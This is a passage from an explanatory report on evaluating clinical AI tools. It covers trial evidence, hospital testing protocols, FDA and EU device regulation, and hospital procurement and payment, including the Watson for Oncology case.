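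The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the trial randomized clinicians, not patients, and the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, and it is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

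Clinicians often didn't take the tool's advice when it was good. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, which probably left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic.

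The trial also found that clinicians with AI wrote better notes, in that reviewers were more likely to agree that the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decision-making. But there was no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or had high blood pressure diagnosed, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

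*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's comments improved care plans written by community health workers in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers examined patients and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading the model's comments. A physician at the clinic saw each patient independently and provided the treatment, then later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but the ratings come from 491 because the order of the plans was not random at first.

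In response to the comments, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%, and most found the advice helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes afterward preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The advice prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but led to unnecessary ones for urinary infections and anemia, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases found.

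Having a person check the advice didn't solve the problem. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. When Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers and the physicians. Missing information, which a better benchmark could capture, was therefore only part of the explanation.

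The physicians in Kano could have been wrong, and the health workers would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor. The patients also never received the advice, so the study can't show whether it would have helped or harmed them. But the study is a strong reason not to judge a language model only by the records written with its help. These models are very good at making a document look complete, and a reviewer who never met the patient can't tell what is missing from it.

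### Newer studies with patients and hospital staff

Some results from late 2026 are more positive, though the studies are small. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that in more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis doctors eventually confirmed. Physicians watched every conversation live. They never had to stop one under the safety criteria set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

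The study suggests that patients can use the chatbot fairly safely while a physician watches, but a clinic would not save time by using it this way. The study had no comparison group and Google's parent company paid for it, so it only weakly supports the title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) describes a randomized pilot with 45 dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals, 42 of whom completed it. One group had a chatbot that used their own clinical data, another had a version without those data, and the third received standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about medication and diet than those with the general one,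 but they did not do significantly better than patients with no chatbot. With 14 patients per group, the trial could have missed a useful effect. Hwang estimates that a proper test would need 50 to 55.

Hospitals that already use a language model can use staff feedback to help predict which answers users will reject. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a system inside the EHR of an academic medical center, where users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer. They trained a simple model to predict, before the answer appeared, whether the user would reject it. Over four and a half months of new feedback, its AUROC was 0.72. A version that used only the wording of the question had an AUROC of 0.62, so including the user's profession and department and which language model was answering improved the predictions.

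Feedback like this is a poor measure of accuracy. Users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents (doctors in training) used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more readily. Users may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because it is too long, or a thumbs-up to a wrong answer because it is convincing. A hospital could use the predictions to choose which answers to check, but clinicians would still need to compare a random sample of answers with the records.

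### When the version changes

Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, because newer models are likely to be better. That is probably true on average, but a new version can be worse at a particular task. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored models on the mental health conversations in HealthBench. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, compared with 0.620 for the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Kimi K3 scored 0.568, compared with 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 9.3% of administrative cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Luna, completed 4.4%.

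A hospital that checks only a language model's overall score can miss a decline in some of its answers. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a medical language model, describes retraining an existing model to stop it from leaving out important points. The model's overall score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601, but the score for one subset of answers fell by 0.252. The developers abandoned that version and tried again with cleaner training data.

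### How a hospital can judge a language model

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarize each new patient's record for the admitting doctor. Public benchmarks can help it choose two or three candidates, especially if the test resembles the job. After that, the hospital needs its own test:

1. Draw a random sample of recent admissions, including nights and weekends, and add some difficult cases on purpose, such as patients with very long records or several allergies. The hospital should report the two groups separately, because only the random sample shows how often errors will occur.
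2. Run the model exactly as staff will use it, with the same instructions and the same access to the record. Running some cases several times will show how much the answers vary.
3. Have two clinicians compare each summary with the full record, without knowing which model wrote it. They should grade the worst error by the harm it could cause: none, minor, a delay in treatment, or serious injury or death. Omissions count too. A summary that leaves out a blood thinner is more dangerous than one with ten clumsy sentences.
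4. Give the summaries to the doctors who will use them. In a simulation, some doctors could work with the summary and others with the record alone, and the hospital could plant a few errors to see whether anyone notices. It should measure the doctors' decisions and the time they take as well as their opinion of the tool.
5. If the results are good, start with a small group of supervised users and keep checking a random sample of summaries. For a use that could change treatment, the hospital should randomize the rollout and compare patient outcomes.
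6. Repeat the test whenever the company changes the model, or anyone changes the instructions or the parts of the record that the model receives.

The sample of summaries has to be large enough to catch rare but serious errors. If clinicians find none in 300 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean two dangerous summaries a day at a hospital that admits 200 patients daily. Finding none in 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%, but at ten minutes per summary, the checking would take one clinician 500 hours. The hospital could have a language model grade the summaries first, as long as clinicians check a sample of its grades, including some of the summaries it passed.

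Repeating the test takes less work if the hospital keeps its cases and the clinicians' grades. It can run the old and new versions on the same records and ask clinicians to look first at the summaries that changed most. It should examine every case where the summary got worse, even if the average improved, and add recent cases each time so that the test reflects the hospital's current patients. Until the new version passes, staff should keep using the old one or, if the company has withdrawn it, go back to reading the record themselves.

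## Meeting the regulator's requirements

If a model is legally a medical device, the company usually needs the FDA's permission before marketing it in the United States, even if the model has done well in tests. The company must then follow rules on record-keeping, complaints and updates. These requirements don't apply to software outside the legal definition, so developers should find out early whether their model is a device.

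### How to tell whether a model is a device

Under US law, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges this intent largely from labels, advertising and instructions. The same code can therefore be a device in one setting and not in another. For example, a program that measures bone density on CT scans is not a device if a university uses it only to study how bones age, but it becomes one when a company sells it to find patients with osteoporosis.

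In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition, including most administrative tools. It also exempted clinical decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians, if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
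3. It supports a health professional's decisions. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.
4. The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the first condition, nearly every imaging model counts as a medical device. The fourth condition is hard for complex risk models to meet, because a doctor can't easily check why a neural network estimated a patient's risk at 37%.

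The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance. Under the strict 2022 version, software usually counted as a device if it gave the probability of a particular disease, supported an urgent decision or offered only one recommendation. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that this conflicted with the law's purpose of regulating tools by their clinical use and not only by how sophisticated their analysis is.

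The FDA replaced that version on January 6, 2026. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) write that the new guidance relaxed key requirements. For example, the FDA no longer plans to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

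| Model | Probably a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that drafts a note from a conversation | No | It doesn't diagnose or treat |
| Software that flags low bone density on CT scans | Yes | It analyzes images |
| Program that shows a doctor which guideline fits a patient, and why | No | The doctor can check the reasoning |
| Alert telling nurses that a patient may have sepsis | Yes | Nurses have little time to check the reasoning |
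| Chatbot sold to tell patients whether they need emergency care | Yes | It advises patients directly |

Real products are often harder to classify than these, and a developer that is unsure can ask the FDA before submitting anything.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA puts devices into Class I, II or III according to risk. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined all 691 products on the FDA's list of AI devices in July 2023 and counted how many had used each route:

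| Route | Kind of device | What the company must show | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device | 668 |
| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without an earlier device for comparison | 20 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 3 |

For a 510(k), the company chooses an earlier device, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The company then submits test results showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For imaging software, a test on stored scans is often enough.

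The predicate needn't use AI. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of the AI devices cleared by this route trace back to devices that don't use AI. For example, software that outlines the liver automatically might name as its predicate a program in which a radiologist draws the outline by hand. Predicates can also form long chains in which each product is compared only with the one before it. Small weaknesses can then build up, and nobody may ever have tested whether the first product helped patients.

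The De Novo route is for devices without a suitable predicate. The eye-screening software LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, took this route in 2018, according to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*. The software gives a result without a doctor reading the image, which no authorized product had done before. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets requirements for that type of device, and later products can use the first one as their predicate, which spares competitors much of the work the first company did.

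Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and only three of the 691 devices had taken it. Most AI software informs a decision that a clinician still makes, which helps keep it out of the highest risk class.

### What a 510(k) summary contains

The FDA publishes a summary for most cleared devices. It names the applicant and the predicate device, states the intended use, compares the two devices and describes the tests. The summary for THINQ, made by CorticoMetrics, is a useful example. The software measures the size of brain structures on MRI scans, which can help doctors assess diseases that shrink parts of the brain.

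According to the extract that Lin and colleagues reproduce, the company tested the accuracy of THINQ by comparing the software's results with brain images that experts had labeled, and its consistency by running it on repeated scans of the same people. Consistency matters because a doctor may compare scans taken a year apart. If the software's measurements of an unchanged brain vary by 3%, a measured 2% loss of volume may just be measurement error.

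These are sensible tests of a measuring tool, but they don't show whether doctors who use THINQ diagnose dementia earlier or treat it differently. The company doesn't have to test this to get 510(k) clearance. It also can't claim that THINQ diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from the size of a brain structure, because the cleared intended use is only to measure the structure.

Other summaries are much vaguer. The extract for GE's Hepatic VCAR, which analyzes liver scans, lists risk analysis, design reviews, performance testing and safety testing, but gives no results. A hospital reading it learns that GE followed a process, but not how often the software is wrong. The Comp2Comp paper, which includes Comp2Comp's weaker results, shows how much more companies could publish.

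### The evidence behind authorized devices

Studies of authorized devices give different totals mainly because their counts end on different dates. The FDA's list had 691 entries in July 2023 and 1,357 in early December 2025, when Abulibdeh and colleagues stopped counting. By September 4, 2026, it had 1,614, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives a total of more than 1,451 for the end of 2025, almost 100 above the early December figure, possibly because the FDA adds devices in batches. Because the list counts authorizations, a product can appear several times if its maker gets new versions cleared.

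The choice of denominator matters even more for the percentages:

| Finding | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary reports a randomized trial | 6 | 368 summaries that state a study design | 1.6% |
| Summary reports a randomized trial | 6 | All 691 devices | 0.9% |
| Summary reports patient outcomes | 3 | All 691 devices | 0.4% |
| Device linked to a registered trial | 34 | All 1,357 devices | 2.5% |
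| Main result of that trial is a patient outcome | 3 | All 1,357 devices | 0.2% |

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's published summaries. Their figure of 1.6% for devices tested in randomized trials leaves out the 323 devices whose summaries didn't state a study design. Counting those devices as having no randomized trial lowers the figure to 0.9%. Some of their makers may have run one, but a company with a good trial would have strong reason to mention it, so 0.9% is probably closer to the truth.

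The summaries omitted other basic information too. Only 166 gave the device's sensitivity, and 31 described the patients' demographics. Of the 305 that reported when the data were collected, 252 used only existing data. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 60 of those 300 patients have the disease and the measured sensitivity is 90%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

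Evidence missing from a summary may still be in the company's full submission, which FDA reviewers see. Hospitals and patients see only the summary. Reporting has improved somewhat. Companies reported results separately for groups such as women or older patients for 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onward, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones.

The count of 34 trials is a minimum because the search relied mainly on registration numbers in the FDA's summaries. A company writes its summary before clearance, so a trial that starts later can't appear there. For example, Transpara, the software used in the Swedish MASAI trial, has FDA clearance, but the search would have found MASAI only if one of Transpara's summaries mentioned it.

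The number of papers found also depends on the search method. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 12 of 1,357 devices to peer-reviewed publications, because they counted only papers from the registered trials. Lin and colleagues searched for product and manufacturer names and found papers on 272 of 691 devices. The 34 studies also include four that the paper's table lists as retrospective, a weaker design, although the abstract describes all 34 as prospective.

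The AI Index counted 536 papers on prospective imaging trials for 2025, which also suggests that the search missed many trials. But this count can't replace the 34, because several papers may report the same trial, some may cover products available only outside the US, and a prospective trial may measure only accuracy.

Most authorized devices have not been tested in a randomized trial, even by a generous count. The 2024 review described earlier found 86 randomized trials of clinical AI of any kind. If each had tested a different authorized device, they would have covered about 6% of the 1,357. More trials and more devices have appeared since. Someone could get a much better estimate by drawing 100 devices at random and searching by product name for every study of each, including studies published after clearance.

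### What avoids FDA review

Exempt decision support is probably the most important category that avoids review, because hospitals use so much of it. Consumer products can also avoid review. MedTech Dive reports that the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

US law is less clear about models that hospitals build for themselves. The requirement to file a 510(k) applies to anyone about to put a device into commercial distribution. A hospital that never sells its model can argue that the requirement doesn't apply to it, and the FDA has generally left such software alone. No rule specifies how much testing the hospital must do instead.

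Sepsis models have been regulated unevenly, even though a false or missed alert does the same harm whoever wrote the software. Hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's model, and UC San Diego had been running its own, COMPOSER, by the time Bayesian Health obtained 510(k) clearance for its system.

UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* complains that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than EHR companies for models that do the same thing. Part of the problem arises before any sale, when university ethics committees decide how risky a study is. Some committees have borrowed FDA standards meant for devices because they lacked other guidance. UC San Diego also says that hospitals hesitate to adopt software without FDA authorization when they can't tell whether authorization is required. The university develops its own models and would benefit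 from lighter rules, but it is right that scrutiny should depend on the risk to patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that FDA clearance proves too little, citing the well-known failures of Epic's first sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. They describe Watson as cleared, but IBM appears to have sold it as decision support without clearance, and Epic's model had none either. If so, the two cases are evidence that too much software avoids review, and we can learn little from them about the quality of the review.

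### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centers

In a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article, Gottlieb proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centers (hospitals tied to medical schools) develop and use. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that he wants Congress to act and thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

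There is a good case for asking less of hospitals that build models for their own use than of commercial developers, without exempting them entirely. A hospital that builds a model knows its own patients, can look up what happened to them and can switch the model off the same day. Much of a commercial developer's application to the regulator is meant to reassure buyers who lack these advantages. But a hospital can be a poor judge of its own work, especially if the model's developer is a senior member of its staff.

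Congress would have to decide whether one center could give its model to another, since the second would lack most of the advantages of having built it. It would also have to decide who checks the tests and whether community hospitals could use the same framework. Limiting the rule to academic centers might make sense because they have more statisticians and engineers, but it would favor the institutions already best equipped.

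Gottlieb had argued for looser rules in 2025, when he wanted the FDA to return to an older reading of the Cures Act that exempted more decision support software from regulation. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that he was a partner at a venture capital firm and sat on the board of Tempus AI, which sells patient data and AI products. These ties don't make him wrong about hospital models, and this proposal would add requirements where few now exist.

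### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Language models fit the existing regulatory routes badly. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA designed its system for products that have a specific use and don't change. A language model can answer questions its maker never tested, and its answers vary.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. The agency's web page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't describe what evidence future applications will need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the main guidance took years to arrive after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI.

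The paper suggests judging risk on two axes. One is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes in four levels. A heart clinic's software might reach each level as follows:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Shows a patient's risk of a future heart attack |
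| Directs someone to act | Strongly urges a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares a change of dose that a nurse must approve |
| Acts alone | Changes the dose without asking anyone |

Changing the dose of a blood thinner would rank higher on the consequences axis than changing the dose of a vitamin. The FDA could ask for more evidence the higher software ranks on either axis.

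The suggested tests draw on how doctors are trained and licensed. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a company would first use benchmarks to show that its product has the necessary medical knowledge, analytical ability and safe behavior. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to care. This "clinical confirmation" could include tests on real patients' data, silent running, conversations with actors playing patients, review by clinicians and prospective studies. The company would have to test the finished product, even if another firm supplied the underlying language model.

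These options can produce very different results. Members of the British public had trouble using chatbots, which a test on stored data would have missed but conversations with untrained people might have revealed. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians' notes improved but patients did not clearly do better, which suggests that a product could pass a review by clinicians without improving care. The forms of confirmation that the FDA would accept for risky uses therefore matter a great deal.

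The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the device is monitored more closely afterward. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. A company also has to set a passing standard before it tests a device, and she thinks the paper doesn't address the basic question of how to do that when the correct output can take many forms.

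Covington also points out that the paper doesn't say which generative AI products are devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires or how the levels relate to Classes I to III. A company can place its chatbot on the two axes and still not know whether it has to apply.

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but warns that badly set requirements could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over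 software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The paper leaves that question open.

Some researchers would go further and license clinical AI much as states license doctors. Penn LDI describes one proposal for a new federal office to do this, especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision. Both this proposal and Gottlieb's plan would need action by Congress.

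### Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers more decision-support software than US law does. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or higher. The maker needs an assessment by a Notified Body, an independent organization that governments designate to check devices. A program that suggests treatments to doctors and explains its reasons may be exempt in the US but need this assessment in the EU.

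In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, think the changes would only partly help. The proposal would make Class I, which normally needs no Notified Body, the default for software. Few products would benefit, however, because software that informs care in a serious situation would still be in Class IIa, as would some software for less serious situations. The proposal would also accept a wider range of evidence, including studies without peer review, and let companies agree on some future updates in advance. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, expect lawmakers to adopt the reform in 2027 or 2028, if they adopt it at all.

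Unlike US law, the European regulation has an explicit exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. For example, a Munich hospital that builds a model to predict kidney failure can use it without a Notified Body's assessment if no equivalent product is on the market. The hospital can't sell the model or give it to a hospital in Vienna that belongs to a different legal entity. If a company starts selling an equivalent product, the Munich hospital loses the exemption.

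The proposed reform would relax these limits. The Munich hospital could transfer its model where public health, patient safety or patient health justified it, and it could keep using the model for ten years after an equivalent product appeared. This would make it much less risky for hospitals to invest in their own models.

Freyer and colleagues doubt that the new conditions would restrict much. Every medical device is supposed to serve patients' health, so citing patients' health would justify almost any transfer. A hospital could also add a feature to its software and say that no product on the market is equivalent. A company might even supply software for hospitals to run as their own, so that it reaches patients without an assessment. Congress would face the same problems if it took up Gottlieb's idea.

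The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements, including data governance, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It treats AI devices that need a Notified Body as high-risk. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. The Commission may waive requirements that duplicate protections in device law, and it has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the rules for doing so. Lawmakers declined to stop the Act's requirements from applying directly to devices, though they could still do so in the wider reform. A company planning a European launch in 2029 therefore doesn't yet know exactly which requirements will apply.

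### Does review prove too little?

Critics of the FDA's standards argue that a 510(k) clearance shows only that software is comparable to an earlier product, not that using it leads to better care, which is what patients want to know. The earlier product may never have shown any benefit either. Once a company can sell its software, it has little reason to pay for a trial that might find no effect. Hospitals may take clearance as proof that a tool is useful, and a useless one can stay in use for years because nobody measures its effect.

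The evidence for much of this is strong. Almost 97% of the devices that Lin and colleagues studied used the 510(k) route, and most published summaries contain little information about accuracy, let alone benefit. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in real care. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (2025), a report from a meeting of more than 60 experts, Angus, Khera and colleagues found little agreed structure for evaluating AI tools compared with drugs.

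Device law has never required every product to improve patient outcomes. Scanners and blood tests reach the market because they measure something accurately, and doctors and researchers then work out when to use them. Accuracy may be enough for a program that measures the aorta as well as a radiologist, but not for software that replaces a human check or causes doctors to withhold treatment, because its effect on patients depends on much more than accuracy.

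Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers afterward. The first stage would be a modest and useful reform, particularly if companies had to publish the results. The fixed sample sizes are harder to defend. A trial of 2,000 sepsis patients would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, while a simple measuring tool may need far fewer patients than that.

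### Does review cost too much?

Other critics argue that regulation harms patients by keeping useful devices out of hospitals. This harm is easy to overlook because the patients a device would have helped don't know it existed, whereas a bad device that injures someone leaves a known victim and may be recalled. Each additional use can require new evidence and paperwork, so companies leave features out, small developers give up, and large firms with regulatory departments face less competition.

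The RealClearHealth opinion article *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) compares the availability of medical AI in the US and other countries. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can report 124 findings in other countries but only five in the US. One review found that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU, compared with 8% in the US. DermaSensor, which helps primary care doctors detect skin cancer, reached Europe and Australia three years before the US.

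Other critics say the rules make products worse. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* contends that developers remove urgent alerts and risk probabilities to keep their software from counting as a device. If so, a tool can show a doctor twenty laboratory results without warning that the patient is probably deteriorating. The January 2026 guidance may have reduced this problem. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on a law firm's website, argues that the FDA's approach will also speed up mergers and lead hospitals to favor companies that are already good at meeting regulatory requirements. In Europe, manufacturers have reported canceling or delaying products because of the device rules, according to Freyer and colleagues.

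Much of this evidence comes from companies, their advisers or groups that favor less regulation. The international comparisons count products, not patients who benefited, and many European devices entered the market under older rules that let makers certify a lot of software themselves. Some of Harrison.ai's 119 missing findings may be valuable, while others may be rare or hard to detect reliably. The FDA's list grew by more than 250 entries between December 2025 and September 2026, which suggests that the US system isn't blocking AI devices in general, though the list doesn't record how many developers gave up before applying.

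A record of abandoned projects would settle the matter. Universities and investors could report which models they dropped, how far each had got, what the regulatory work would have cost, and whether another problem, such as the lack of a paying customer, would have stopped it anyway. Without such a record, even a true account of one delayed product can't show how common the problem is.

Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let some AI devices onto the market without review, which would have avoided some of these costs but relied on the agency to catch problems later. According to a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, the FDA had itself recognized that its market surveillance was inadequate (cited in STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices*, 2026). The FDA denied the petition in April 2026. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate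 AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) notes that the proposal would have favored large developers, so it would have done little for the start-ups and university groups that find the process hardest.

The two complaints can both be true, because a company can spend heavily on documenting its procedures, electrical safety and the history of its predicate device without learning whether the software helps anyone. Regulators could require less of this documentation for low-risk tools and better clinical evidence for tools that replace human judgment.

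The FDA is trying a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies collect data from real use without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. The pilot could provide useful evidence if the FDA publishes how patients fared, including those who stopped using the products, and removes any product that doesn't work.

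## Buying a model: company claims, contracts and payment

A company with permission to sell its model still has to persuade hospitals to buy it. A committee of clinicians, data staff, lawyers and finance managers often makes the decision. Regulatory clearance leaves many of the committee's questions unanswered, such as how well the model works on the hospital's own patients and what the whole project will cost.

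The price of the software is only part of that cost. The AAMC (2026), which represents teaching hospitals, lists legal advice, connection to the EHR, testing, staff training and continued monitoring among the other expenses. It reports that its members find it hard to weigh the performance of AI tools against their cost.

### What to ask the seller

| Request | What the committee needs to see |
|---|---|
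| Training population | Hospitals, years, ages, diagnoses, and the scanners or record systems that produced the data |
| External results | Number of patients with the condition, the threshold and the false alarms, from hospitals that played no part in development |
| Subgroup results | The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity and department, with the number of cases in each group |
| Known failures | Patients the company excluded, complaints, and hospitals that stopped using the product |
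| Update policy | How much notice the company gives, whether the hospital can refuse, and results for the old and new versions on the same cases |

Sellers usually offer to put the committee in touch with satisfied customers, but hospitals that stopped using the product often give more useful information.

Companies commonly treat their code, trained models and training data as trade secrets. Some also withhold the model's inputs, the names of the hospitals that supplied data, or results from other customers. Secrecy about the code rarely matters to a buyer, who could learn little from millions of parameters, but secrecy about the inputs can matter a lot. In Epic's first sepsis model, for example, a doctor's antibiotic order could help trigger an alert, and a hospital that knew this would read the alert differently.

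A company can reveal sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement. The committee should still refuse any clause that stops the hospital from publishing its own test results, because such clauses prevent later buyers from learning about a product's failures. The CTA, a technology trade group, has asked the FDA to streamline its transparency metrics. A short standard list would make products easier to compare, as long as it still included external results.

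### The federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that want federal certification for their EHR systems to disclose some of this information. All the large companies want certification, because Medicare pays hospitals less if they don't use a certified system. For each predictive model that the company supplies as part of the system, users must be able to look up 31 items, including its purpose, training data, fairness checks and update schedule.

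The rule has large gaps. A start-up that sells directly to a hospital has no such duty, although the EHR must include a place for the hospital to record the same information. An EHR company can also comply by stating that no external test results are available.

In December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in its certification rules, and it took comments until late February 2026. A committee should check whether the office has finalized the change before relying on the rule. Writing the 31 items into the contract is safer, and it also works for companies that the rule never covered.

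### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals in several countries before there was good independent evidence for it. The software used the details of a cancer patient's case to sort possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had helped train it. It apparently lacked FDA clearance, so buyers couldn't rely on a regulator's review either.

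*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares IBM's claims about Watson with later evidence. IBM publicized agreement of up to 96% between Watson and a tumor board, a group of specialists who discuss each case together. A later Korean study of colon cancer found that Watson's "recommended" treatments matched the doctors' choices in only 48.9% of cases, or 65.8% if treatments "for consideration" were also counted. Among patients aged 70 and over, agreement was only about 20%.

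Comparing 96% with 48.9% is a little unfair to IBM because the 96% was for lung cancer. IBM's own figure for colon cancer, from the same hospital in India, was 81%, still well above both Korean results. Lobentanzer attributes the gap partly to how each study defined agreement and partly to differences in guidelines, insurance coverage and patients.

Even a true figure of 96% would have been weak evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a cancer with one standard treatment and the other 20 are difficult cases. Software that suggests the standard treatment for everyone will agree with the doctors about 80 times, but it won't help with the difficult cases, where they wanted advice. High agreement can also mean that the software repeats the doctors' mistakes. The software can also disagree with a doctor without being wrong, because the doctor may have chosen a different drug when the patient's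 insurance didn't cover the one Watson recommended.

A better test would focus on the disagreements. Specialists could judge the two treatment plans without knowing which came from the software. It would take a trial to find out whether patients did better with the software's advice.

In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect, and that its trainers had relied more on invented cases than on real patients. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. A committee that had asked for external results by cancer type and a description of the training cases would have had good reason to delay buying Watson.

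### How hospitals recover the cost

Many companies charge a subscription based on the number of doctors, beds or scans, and the hospital has to cover it with new revenue or savings. Medicare pays a fixed amount for most hospital stays, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and procedures, so using a model during the stay usually doesn't increase the payment.

Medicare makes an exception for some new products through add-on payments. To qualify, according to the AAMC, a product must have been on the market for less than two to three years, offer a substantial clinical improvement and meet certain FDA requirements, and the ordinary payment must be inadequate. Viz.ai's stroke detection software qualified in 2020, for up to $1,040 per patient. These payments are temporary, so a hospital that buys a model because of them must later find other funding. The AAMC wants Medicare to extend them to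 outpatient care.

Outside the hospital ward, a clinician may be able to bill for each use of the software under a dedicated billing code. Eye-screening software such as LumineticsCore has had one since 2021. But private insurers don't have to pay for software just because it has a code, and Medicare covers it only if it is FDA-authorized, falls within a benefit category and is "reasonable and necessary".

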